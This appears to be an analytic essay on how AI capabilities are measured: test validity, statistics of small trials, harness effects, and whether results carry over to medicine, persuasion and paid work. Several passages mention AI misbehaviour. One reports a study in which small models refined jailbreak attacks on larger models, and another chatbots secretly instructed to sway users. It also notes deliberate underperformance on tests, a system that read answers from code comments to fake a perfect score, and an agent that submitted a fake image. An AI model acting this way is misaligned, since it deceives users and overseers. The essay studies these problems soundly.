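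But two benchmarks can rank models similarly without measuring the same ability. Height and vocabulary rise together in children, and reasoning and knowledge may rise together in models because both improve with more training. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. Their method can at least separate some concepts, since models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of accepting harmless ones. Still, a law that set separate thresholds for "reasoning" and "knowledge" could end up applying the same threshold twice.

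Poor validity can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used five copies of a small open model (1.2 billion parameters) to attack the safeguards of two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The copies shared what had worked and refined it over 15 rounds, sending 225 attacks to each target. The two targets then marked each other's answers, counting how often the attacks got the model to comply. One researcher read every answer marked as a success and kept only those that gave concrete, usable help in causing harm.

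| Target | Successes according to the AI judge | Answers with usable harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.9% | 45.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 0% |

GPT-4o, acting as judge, had often mistaken Claude's structured refusals for compliance. A buyer who rejected every model with a success rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the large difference between them. Claude's rate of zero depends on one person's reading, and nobody recorded the individual decisions. Three automated graders using a published standard put Claude's rate between about 2% and 12%, but they also found GPT-4o far worse. Both models are now old, so these results are evidence about the judging, not about which company's current models are safer.

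### What ten attempts can show

A valid test can still include too few attempts to show how reliably a system can do something. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. This showed that the model could complete the attack but left its success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65%. (Over many repeated experiments, intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate at least 95% of the time.) OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts the same month, with an interval of about 3% to 56%. With so few attempts, the two results can't show which model was better.

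These figures come from what statisticians call the exact method. A common approximation gives 11% to 60% for 3 successes in 10. For Larkfield's 7 successes in 20, the approximation gives 18% to 57% and the exact method gives 15% to 59%. A rule that compares the bottom of the range with a threshold should specify which method to use.

Failures are harder to interpret. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

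1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose testers make 60 attempts and every one fails. A true success rate of 5% would produce that result about 5% of the time, so 5% is roughly the highest rate that the test leaves plausible. At that rate, an attacker who made 60 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%, even though the testers had seen only failures. The 5% figure is an upper limit rather than the most likely rate, but the testers would need about 300 attempts, all failures, to lower it to 1%.

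Sixty attempts may not cost much. At the $50 or so that Thesis9 estimated for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, they would come to $3,000.

The formula can also exaggerate the danger, because attempts are often not independent. A model might have a 10% chance per attempt against half of all networks and no chance against the rest. Its average success rate would be 5%, but 60 attempts against one randomly chosen network would succeed only about half the time, because repetition doesn't help against a network the model can't crack. An attacker also has to recognise success. A hacker knows when an attack has worked, but a novice with 60 different recipes for a poison may not know which one is right.

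How reliable a model must be to count as capable depends on the use. A 5% success rate would make an accounting assistant useless, but it may be enough for a criminal who can keep trying. Harding and Sharadin similarly point out that people may worry about hate speech if a model produces it in any situation at all.

### Why weak tests prove little

These calculations apply only to the conditions that the testers used. Sixty failures with one harness put an upper bound on the success rate with that harness. The rate could be far higher with a better harness, and no confidence interval from the original test would account for this.

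A model can fail for reasons that have little to do with ability. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) points out that a single wrong answer may come from unstable output, an ambiguous question, or software that misread the reply. The paper treats a capability as a stable pattern over many similar cases. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that a model may refuse the question or deliberately underperform. It lists repeated runs with varied prompts as good practice.

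This matters because developers often infer safety from low scores. According to the Frontier Model Forum, one common method is to show that a new model performs worse than an earlier one that the developer already considered safe. If the testers put more effort into the old model than the new one, the comparison doesn't show that the new model is safe. The comparison can also miss new kinds of ability. The Forum gives the example of a model that scores below its rivals on general benchmarks but has a new way of taking in information that would make it more useful in a biology lab.

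Better elicitation can mean better prompts, worked examples, more time, instructions to reason step by step, or further training. If a little extra training makes a model succeed, Harding and Sharadin regard that as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability. They suggest measuring how hard an ability is to bring out by the amount of computing needed.

Riegler and colleagues conclude that a developer's result is a lower bound on what its model can do. That holds only if the successes were genuine. When Riegler and colleagues built a system to find security flaws, an early version read the answers from comments in the program under test and reported a perfect score. Failure by several independent teams with large budgets, good tools and the freedom to retrain the model is much better evidence of inability than failure after one afternoon of prompting. Even then, the developer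 cannot know what other people will get out of its model, which Riegler and colleagues admit is also the best argument for restricting access to it.

### Which part has the capability

If the harness makes so much difference, the capability may not belong to the model. Riegler and colleagues tested this with a program of about 550 lines containing nine deliberate security flaws. The full system found all nine by combining the same small model with conventional tools for spotting suspicious code, test inputs prepared by hand, and software that detects crashes. With the hand-built parts removed, the model could not trigger any of the flaws. It pointed to the right line for two and correctly identified the type of flaw for only one.

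The perfect score means little by itself, because the researchers had tuned the system on those nine flaws. The gap between the two results is more informative, since the model and the program were the same in both. It shows that conventional software was responsible for nearly all of the success in this case, but not that harnesses matter more than models in general. Riegler and colleagues did not try a larger model, which might have found the flaws unaided. For evidence about stronger models, they cite separate work on a system called AgentFlow, in which the same model's success rate on 89 tasks ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. Any summary figure also depends on the harness, including a time horizon, which is the length of task (in skilled-human working time) that a model completes half the time.

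Harding and Sharadin instead identify a language model with its core mathematical function and count everything else, even the software that cuts text into pieces for it, as background conditions. Taken literally, this means the small model could find all nine flaws, because it did so under some conditions. They avoid this conclusion by treating a model with sufficiently complex scaffolding as a new model. That seems right, but evaluators must still decide what counts as sufficiently complex. A simpler safeguard is to report results with and without the main parts of the harness, including results for the harness with no model.

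The boundary also affects who should answer for a result such as the security firm's 15 successes in 20 with Larkfield's model. Larkfield never ran that test and may have been unable to predict the score. Riegler and colleagues argue that the duty to assess a capability should fall on whoever controls the system and can foresee what it will do, which here means the firm.

They find the same principle in existing EU law. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the duties of its provider, and under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is responsible for the security of the components it builds into a product. But neither law has a category for someone who assembles a harness. Under the European Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the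 original training compute, a threshold that building a harness doesn't meet because it uses no training compute.

The AI Act arguably covers the firm already, because anyone who puts an AI system into service is a provider. Riegler and colleagues reply that a firm may use a harness only for internal testing and never put it into service in the legal sense. The rule about modifications also applies only if the original system was high-risk, which a general-purpose model may not be. These problems show that the law is unclear, but they don't show that harness builders escape it entirely, since a court might still read the existing categories broadly.

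A duty on harness builders would have limited reach, because criminals would ignore it and Riegler and colleagues intend it only for those who produce capability figures or rely on them, such as evaluators and buyers. It also wouldn't excuse Larkfield, since a developer can foresee that customers will build better harnesses than its own, even if it can't foresee how well those harnesses will work. Riegler and colleagues would require developers to publish their results as lower bounds, disclose the test conditions, and keep monitoring use where they can. Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can no longer monitor or recall them, so it would have to do its most thorough testing before release.

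### What a capability claim should state

Jo and Wilson propose an "Evaluation Card" on which evaluators say what a higher score means, whether the tasks rely on distinct skills, which conditions they varied or held fixed, and whether another theory of capability would give a different answer. A claim that a regulator intends to act on needs some further details, particularly about the harness and the effort behind the test. Larkfield's might read as follows, with invented details:

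| Item | Larkfield's statement |
|---|---|
| Task | Reach a marked file on a simulated company network with no security team watching |
| Conditions | The release version of the model, with safeguards off and up to eight hours per run |
| Tools | A command line and common attack software, with no hints about the network |
| Attempts | 20 runs, all reported, with 7 successes |
| Effort | Two engineers spent three weeks improving the prompts and harness, with no further training of the model |
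| Uncertainty | A success rate of 15% to 59% by the exact method, for this network and harness only |

A claim that the model can't do something needs the same details, and the entry for effort matters even more. If all 20 runs had failed, Larkfield could have said with 95% confidence that the success rate was below about 14% on this network with this harness. To argue that the model couldn't hack, Larkfield would also have to explain why three weeks of work by two engineers was comparable to the effort an attacker might make.

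## Does a test result hold in other social settings?

Larkfield's statement covers one simulated network, one harness and an attack that nobody is trying to stop. A real hospital has older software, a night shift of technicians, and patients who depend on the machines. It can use the test result to help assess its own network only if the two settings are alike in the ways that affect the outcome. Applying a result to a new setting is harder when the result depends on people. A chatbot that diagnoses well by itself may do badly with a worried patient, and one that persuades people in a paid experiment may persuade few in daily use.

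### Chatbots with and without patients

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured how much difference users make. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The Oxford-led researchers then randomly divided 1,298 people in the UK into four groups. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

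When given the full scenarios, the chatbots named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose responses about as well as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

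Information was lost both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. The researchers read 30 conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out facts that the chatbot needed. Across all conversations, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only about 66% to 73% of the time, and users often failed to recognise it. About 34% of the conditions that the chatbots suggested were correct, compared with 38.7% of those in users' final answers, so users picked out the correct suggestions little better than chance. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, because one match was enough and a chatbot that listed more conditions than the participants' average of 1.33 had more chances to be right. But the scoring can't explain why people with a chatbot did worse than people without one.

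Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. Bean and colleagues gave the chatbots 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with an AI model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their performance on a scenario was unrelated to that of real people.

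The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may do better with users. But Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, gave 45 cases to 22 ChatGPT models and found no overall improvement with newer ones. Their paper came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover models released since.

Changing how a chatbot conducts the conversation may help more than changing the model. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app to five versions of a chatbot that discussed their own symptoms. One version let the user lead, and the other four asked follow-up questions, as a doctor would. The versions that asked questions were about 28% more accurate on average. Their top five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user reported getting from a clinician about 72% to 78% of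 the time, depending on the interview style. Follow-up questions address the problem of patients who leave things out, but the study doesn't show whether patients ignore good suggestions, because it measured only the accuracy of the chatbot's list.

Comments from a patient's friends or relatives can change the medical advice an AI system gives. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* describes a test of the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026, using 60 cases under 16 sets of conditions. In borderline cases, the odds of a changed recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the description included friends or relatives playing down the symptoms. Most of the changes were towards less urgent care. A test that presented only the symptoms would not have detected this effect.

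### Persuasion in experiments and in daily use

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and people persuade others in text conversations about UK policy. The AI moved people's agreement with a policy by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something non-political. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by about 8 points, even though they had chosen the issues and researched them in advance. In a separate test, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21p, compared with about 7p for talking to a professional fundraiser.

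Even this advantage depended on the medium. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's effect also shrank over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered the questions again five to ten months later.

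Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied conditions closer to daily use. They recruited 3,160 US voters who had already spent four weeks using a chatbot the researchers had built. For the next eight weeks, some participants' chatbots had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Everyone else used the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

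Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. If participants had been voting on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, which is within the margin of error, and the open conversation would have shifted it by about 21 points.

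One reason for the difference is that the subject rarely came up, even though the researchers had chosen it for its links to everyday talk about money and work. Two-fifths of the people with the secretly instructed chatbot never saw a mention of it. The average effect on a group can be split into two parts:

average effect = share of people reached × effect on those reached

The secret instructions raised the share of people who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on those people was 0.068, so the overall effect was 0.51 × 0.068, or about 0.035. If the secret arguments had worked as well as the open conversation, the same exposure would have produced an effect of 0.51 × 0.36, or about 0.18. About half of the drop from 0.36 to 0.035 is therefore because fewer people encountered the argument. Most of the rest is because the argument had less effect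 on those who did. Sentences naming the policy totaled a median of 54 words per conversation under the secret instructions, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Timing probably also mattered, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately. Among participants who had an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14. The researchers caution that participants' own behaviour determined who was in this group.

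The two studies are compatible and bear on different dangers. Hackenburg's result is more relevant to a regulator worried about campaigns that hold text conversations with voters, while the eight-week experiment is more relevant to one worried that a company will quietly change its assistant's instructions. However, the eight-week experiment covered a single issue and a deliberately restrained form of persuasion. Its participants also knew they were in a study, and the researchers paid them to have at least ten conversations a week.

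The provider's incentives are part of the setting too. People who used the secretly instructed chatbot found it slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that depends on subscriptions has a reason to avoid that reaction, but a government that provides the only available chatbot may not.

### Benchmark tasks and paid work

Tests of economic usefulness have the same problem. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 finished freelance projects in fields including architectural design, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. Each AI agent got the client's brief and files, and trained evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. Models were already doing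 much better on benchmarks of software, research and writing, but those subjects make up only part of freelance work.

Scores have since risen quickly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November.

Some of the July improvement came from the harness, in which a second agent acted as a demanding client and sent poor work back. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, while its rivals could spend only $50. A business with a smaller budget should therefore expect a lower success rate. 新智元 reports that AI judges, which would have been much cheaper than people, overrated GPT-5.5's work by a factor of nearly three. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of a 3D model, which a judge could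 detect only by opening the model itself.

Even 41.3% isn't the share of remote jobs that AI can do, because Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that required dealing with people and projects whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. The freelancers also supplied a written brief for every project, while many employees have to work out for themselves what their employer wants.

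Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on its index of benchmark results. One research group's standards may be unusual, but an employer deciding whether to give its own work to a model needs a test like this more than it needs the index.

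### Languages and values

In the Oxford trial, a chatbot told a user in Britain to call Triple Zero, the Australian emergency number. Medical knowledge could not prevent this error, because the right number depended on where the user lived. Much of the evidence on AI and users also comes from people who speak English. The Oxford trial required participants to speak it, and Hackenburg's participants were all fluent, so we can infer little from either result about people who use a chatbot in Telugu or Swahili.

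Values also vary between places. In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that evaluators should treat generative AI as a "pluralist sociotechnical system". It is sociotechnical because machines, people and institutions produce its effects together, and pluralist because those people disagree about values. Johnson calls these interactions Machine–Society–Human Loops. For example, an automated house-price estimate can influence what buyers pay, and those payments then become data for later estimates.

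Johnson's World Values Benchmark puts the pluralist idea into practice. It uses questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and similar subjects. The benchmark estimates how likely a model is to give each possible answer, averages over different wordings, and corrects for a tendency to favour some options. It then compares the resulting distribution with the answers people gave in each country. One measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

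D = Σ p · log(p / q)

The terms p and q are the probabilities of each answer in the two distributions, and D is zero when the distributions match exactly. The model Johnson tested was closest to Russia and Vietnam and furthest from the Netherlands on whether people would object to having homosexual neighbours. In other experiments, GPT-3 sometimes altered or reversed the values in texts from several languages.

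These models are several generations old, and a model's survey answers may not predict the advice it gives. Johnson also wants evaluation to describe values rather than prescribe them, which leaves a regulator without a pass mark. A description could still help a Dutch school choose an AI tutor by showing that a model's answers differ from those of most Dutch people, which an average score for "good values" would not show.

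### When a result carries over

These studies suggest six conditions to compare before applying a result somewhere new.

| Condition | What to compare | A difference that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Length, subject and standard of success | Models that led Epoch's index fell short of its standard for employees |
| Users | Knowledge, motives and ways of asking | The public got less out of chatbots than doctors' written scenarios did |
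| Language | Language, dialect and local facts | A British user got an Australian emergency number |
| Tools | Harness, budget, time and medium | Shorter, slower replies removed AI's advantage over coached debaters |
| Oversight | Who checks the output or resists the attack | Larkfield's test network had no security team |
| Stakes | The cost of mistakes and the rewards for success | Giving away part of £1 is easier than giving away a month's pay |

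No two settings match on all six, and they don't have to. A difference matters only if it is likely to change the result, and then its direction matters too. The hospital's security team should make an attack less likely to succeed than in Larkfield's test, while its older software and an attacker with a better harness should make success more likely. The test alone doesn't show which effect is larger, so the hospital shouldn't use 35% as an estimate of its own risk.

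It can still use the seven successes as a warning and look for the same weaknesses in its own network. Reassuring results are less likely to hold elsewhere, since a model that fails against a well-defended bank may still succeed against a hospital with weaker defences. For claims about benefits, successes are the results less likely to hold elsewhere. A chatbot's success with doctors, for example, is weak evidence that it will help patients.

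### What people are actually able to do

In philosophy and development economics, "capability" has another meaning. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use it for what a person is actually able to do and be. In Sen's example, a fasting person and a starving person may eat equally little, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. Sen calls the things people do and are, such as being well fed or taking part in community life, "functionings". A person's capability is the range of functionings they are able to achieve.

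London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, applied this approach to AI, using Sen's notation:

b = f(x; s, c)

A person's resources, x, can include an AI system as well as money or information. The person also has characteristics, c, such as eyesight or physical strength, and lives under social conditions, s. Each way of using the resources, f, results in a set of functionings, b. The person's freedom, Q, consists of every b they could reach by choosing different resources and different ways of using them.

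Suppose a chatbot correctly tells two people to see a doctor within a day. One lives near a clinic and has paid sick leave, while the other lives three hours away and would lose a day's wages. The advice helps the second person far less because it is hard to act on. An evaluation of the chatbot would count both answers as successes, whereas an evaluation based on Q would measure whether each person could now get treatment.

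The approach also separates helping people from steering them. London and Heidari argue that real assistance must advance the plans and projects that matter to the person, and they contrast it with deception, coercion, exploitation, domination and unjustified paternalism. The secretly instructed chatbot in the eight-week experiment may have answered most questions well, but it was also working against its users' views without telling them. London and Heidari reject the common practice of reducing well-being to a single number, because that implies that any part of a life can be traded for any other. On their view, people have a claim to a basic minimum in each important area of life, so faster shopping can't make up for losing access to a doctor.

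People's real options are hard to measure because researchers normally see only what people choose. A patient who stays at home may have been unable to reach the clinic or may have preferred to wait. Asking people about their options can also mislead researchers because, as Sen pointed out, those who have had few opportunities may learn to expect little. People can also feel helped without being able to do more. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment, offered to 5,960 US adults, in which people more often felt prepared for a doctor's appointment after using a specialised AI agent than after using an ordinary chatbot. The survey came straight after the conversation, so it couldn't show whether their appointments went better.

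Theorists also disagree about which functionings to count. Nussbaum proposed a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health and control over one's environment, while Sen preferred to leave the choice to public debate. London and Heidari don't recommend turning their model into an automatic compliance check.

An experiment can avoid part of the problem by giving people a goal and seeing whether they can reach it. The Oxford trial did this for one functioning, deciding where to seek care. Because every participant was trying to find the right answer, failure was evidence of inability, not of a different preference. This resembles Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model succeeds when it tries, except that the person and the chatbot together replace the model. But the trial left out the obstacles that come after the decision, such as distance, cost and waiting lists. Measuring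 those would require following people after they close the chat.

### Too many settings to test

Nobody can test every setting. Even if each of the six conditions had only five possibilities, there would be 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations, and developers could reasonably refuse to run a randomised trial for each.

Sampling reduces the number. If testers know how often people use a system in each kind of setting, they can weight the results accordingly:

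overall success rate = Σ w · p

Here w is a setting's share of use and p is the success rate there. Suppose a medical chatbot succeeds 90% of the time with nurses and 40% of the time with the public. A test with equal numbers of each would give 65%. But if the public accounts for 95% of actual use, the overall success rate is 42.5%.

But an average can hide failures in a small group. A random sample the size of the Oxford trial would include only about 13 people from a group that makes up 1% of the population. Even if the chatbot worked for all 13, its failure rate for the whole group could plausibly be 20%. Testers therefore need to recruit extra people from groups for whom a failure is especially likely or especially harmful.

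Repeating a test in one very different setting can also be more informative than adding people to the original sample. Breda and colleagues repeated their test with 1,509 people from a general US survey panel, whose mix of illnesses was noticeably different from that of the Fitbit users in the original sample. The chatbot's accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 77.7% in the original sample. This is good evidence that the result extends beyond people who wear fitness trackers, but it doesn't show whether the result holds outside the United States.

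Local testing makes sense where the organisation using a system knows things its developer doesn't, such as which languages a hospital's patients speak and how long they wait for an appointment. Such tests need not be expensive. The Oxford researchers paid each participant £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, although staff time would have cost much more. But a small clinic may lack the skills to design a trial, and if dozens of clinics ran slightly different tests, their results would be hard to compare. A shared protocol with room for local questions would help with both problems.

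Monitoring after release covers settings that nobody thought to test, as well as changes that the system itself causes. It can track how often a situation arises, how the system responds, what users then do, and what happens to them. Velez and colleagues recommend measuring how often persuasive content reaches people in ordinary use. They cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude in September 2026, which found that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. They also suggest having outsiders regularly send chatbots the same prompts and look for political changes in the answers.

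Neither method shows what happens to users afterwards. A chat log can record bad medical advice but not whether the patient followed it, and without a comparison group it is hard to tell whether the patient would have done better with a search engine. Breda and colleagues collected some outcome data by asking participants two weeks later whether they had received a diagnosis, but only 1,228 of the 13,917 reported one during the study.

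How much testing can wait until after release depends on whether the harm can be undone. If a hospital's chatbot sends too many people with colds to the emergency department, the hospital can notice within weeks and change the chatbot, so a small local trial followed by close monitoring may be enough. If a model helps someone shut down the hospital's network, monitoring will detect the problem after the damage has begun. Developers have to test for such dangers before release, in the worst setting they can reasonably foresee, such as a badly defended network and an attacker with plenty of time and money.

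## Who chooses what is measured?

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that whoever designs a set of tests decides which capabilities to measure, how to weight them, how hard the tasks should be and when to retire them. Larkfield chose to test for hacking, but a call-centre worker might have cared more about jobs, and a person who labelled its training data might have cared more about pay. People can agree on what a test found and still disagree about whether it was the right test to run. A set of evaluations is pluralist if people with different interests and values can see their concerns tested and contest the testers' categories.

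### What developers and outsiders cover

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, such as academic papers and leaderboards. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources without developers' involvement. The researchers scored how each report or source covered seven kinds of social impact, from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough detail to understand the test and interpret its results). They also held ten interviews with people from companies and nonprofits that develop models.

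| Social impact | Example | Release reports that left it out | Outside results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | Harmful associations with a group | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content | Hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance | Worse answers in some languages | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | Carbon emissions from training | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data | 83% | 162 |
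| Financial cost | The bill for computing | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | Pay and conditions of data labellers | 92% | 0 |

The last column counts each model separately, so a paper that tests ten models adds ten results.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outsiders' work averaged 2.64. Part of that gap comes from the method, because the researchers found outside work by searching for each topic, whereas a release report scored 0 on every topic it left out. For sensitive content, the published averages imply that the release reports that covered the topic scored about 1.8, which is much closer to the outsiders' average but still well below it.

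Outsiders can test a model for bias by asking it questions, but they can't learn from its answers how many people labelled its training data, what those people earned or how much electricity the training used. One interviewee complained that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's postcode, which makes its environmental impact hard to estimate. Developers rarely publish results about data labelling and nobody else can, so someone worried about data labellers has almost none to put before a regulator.

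Some gaps in evaluation exist because there are no good tests, but others look like developers' choices. One interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content gets the most attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear of embarrassment. Developers have also cut back on environmental reporting, which they know how to do. Its average score fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. These averages cover only 4 and 11 models, but the decline also appears within individual companies. The trend for bias is less clear, because reporting fell for several years and then partly recovered in the last quarter studied.

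Reuel and colleagues measured how much detail a report gave, and a detailed report can still describe a poor test. They also left out joint evaluations with bodies such as the AI Security Institute, because those covered other dangers, such as biological weapons. The study therefore shows that how likely a person's concern is to be tested depends heavily on what the concern is, but not that developers test too little overall.

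### Who builds the tests

Even when somebody tests for a concern, the test may reflect a narrow group's view of it. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks in which elite Western institutions had created most of the popular ones. Several had disproportionately many questions about men or Western places. A model could score well on such a benchmark, which its makers present as a test of facts about the world, and still answer questions about most of the world poorly. Another benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts, uses an automated classifier to score hateful language. Many evaluators adopted the benchmark, and the classifier's built-in judgements became a common standard for what counts as toxic.

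Branford and Kraft treat benchmarking as a case of what the political theorist Iris Marion Young called structural injustice, in which many people's ordinary and defensible choices keep disadvantaging the same groups. A researcher uses a popular benchmark so that others can compare the results, and a journalist reports the ranking. A small laboratory that can't afford to compete then loses attention, although nobody meant to exclude it. Branford and Kraft argue from theory and examples, so they can't show how large the harm is, but they explain why good intentions haven't fixed the problem.

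The people who know most about a harm often can't build a test for it. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* cites clinicians, teachers and legal scholars, who may see how AI affects people but lack the technical skill to create a benchmark. *A Cross Community Agenda for Speech AI* (2026) suggests pairing every overall score with at least one evaluation in which the people affected decide what counts as success. That evaluation could be a close study of a few people chosen for their differences. For example, a company selling speech recognition might publish its average error rate alongside an account of how the system works for someone who stammers.

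### Scoring participation

Mushkani's *AI Pluralism Index* (2026) rates developers on how far the people affected by AI can influence its goals, data, safeguards and use. It has four equally weighted parts: participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability. Most indicators score 0, 0.5 or 1. A public consultation earns credit only if the developer publishes what became of the proposals, and full credit requires participants from several regions of the world. A language counts only if the developer has translated at least three of the following: the interface, the help pages, the policies and the appeals process.

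Only public evidence counts toward a score, because the people affected can't inspect documents behind a login or a confidentiality agreement. This lets anyone check a score, but a developer that changes its model after private meetings with a patients' group gets no credit for it.

The index handles missing evidence by calculating three scores. Suppose that evidence exists for a share c of the indicators, and that the average score on those is s. Then, if coverage is the same in all four parts:

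lowest score = c · s

known-only score = s

highest score = c · s + (1 − c)

The lowest score treats everything unknown as 0, and the highest treats it as 1. In a pilot using evidence gathered up to September 2025, OpenAI had the best known-only score, 0.32, with evidence for about 40% of indicators. Anthropic came next, with a score of 0.20 and evidence for about 28%. By the formulas above, OpenAI's range would be about 0.13 to 0.73 and Anthropic's about 0.06 to 0.78. These ranges overlap too much to show which company is more open to influence. Meta and UNICEF's innovation office both scored about 0.14. Median coverage was only about 18%.

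A company can also raise its known-only score by publishing evidence only where it does well. Mushkani recommends that buyers use the lowest score and set a minimum for each of the four parts. However, zeros and unknowns are hard to tell apart because the general scoring guide gives 0 when no verifiable document exists. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* handles missing evidence differently. It asks companies to report on themselves, and in 2025 its staff gathered the information for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, and used an AI agent to look for anything the staff had missed.

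A high score on the pluralism index wouldn't prove that the public had changed anything, because a developer can earn credit for a consultation in which it rejects every proposal, provided it publishes its reasons. Requiring reasons has some value, but a developer could consult widely and still test only for hacking.

### Many preferences, one set of categories

In a later paper, *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026), who also wrote the index, argues that a project can collect many people's preferences and still impose one way of describing the world. Mushkani calls this "ontological flattening", which happens when designers turn a contested idea into a fixed category or measure, disagreement disappears from the results, and the people affected have no real power to revise the category. Simplifying is acceptable if the designers limit its scope, explain their choices, keep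 a record of dissent and let people appeal.

Mushkani illustrates the problem with three projects about cities. In one, 30 community organisations took part in a two-year process that produced 634 ideas about good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, such as comfort and safety. Participants then made 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and the researchers used majority votes to train an image generator. People favoured its images more often than the original model's, so the participation seems to have helped. But many comparisons ended with no preference, which might have meant that the images were equally good, that they showed too little to judge, or that people disagreed about what comfort was. Training on winners and losers discards this information.

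In another project, researchers trained a model on ratings of 60 locations and used it to rate how inclusive streets looked in about 45,000 photographs. Participants had linked inclusivity to acceptance and belonging, which a photograph can hardly show. The third project tested seven AI models on 100 city scenes, using labels from 12 people as the correct answers. On some questions those people disagreed more than chance would predict, so those questions had no stable correct answer.

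Mushkani worked on all three projects and chose them partly because they suited the theme, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. The problem is probably worse for ideas such as "safe" or "inclusive" than for hacking. But even Larkfield's test counts all successful break-ins the same, although stealing a price list does very different harm from disabling a ventilator.

The remedy is to give people authority over the categories as well as a chance to fill them in. Mushkani distinguishes consultation, which lets people speak, from stronger arrangements, such as the right to help define categories, halt a release, or have a named person answer an objection. An auditor would record the evidence for such rights as documented, partly documented, absent or unknown, and would not give an overall score. Nobody has yet shown that different auditors would reach the same conclusions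 or that this method of auditing improves decisions.

### Several measures in place of one score

The weights in a single score can also hide disagreement. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco recommend "metrics pluralism", which means using several measures that each capture one aspect of a system and constrain one another. In their example, a buyer might judge hiring software on accuracy, equal selection rates across groups, and stability when the applicants change.

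Suppose a buyer is choosing between two such systems, with these invented results:

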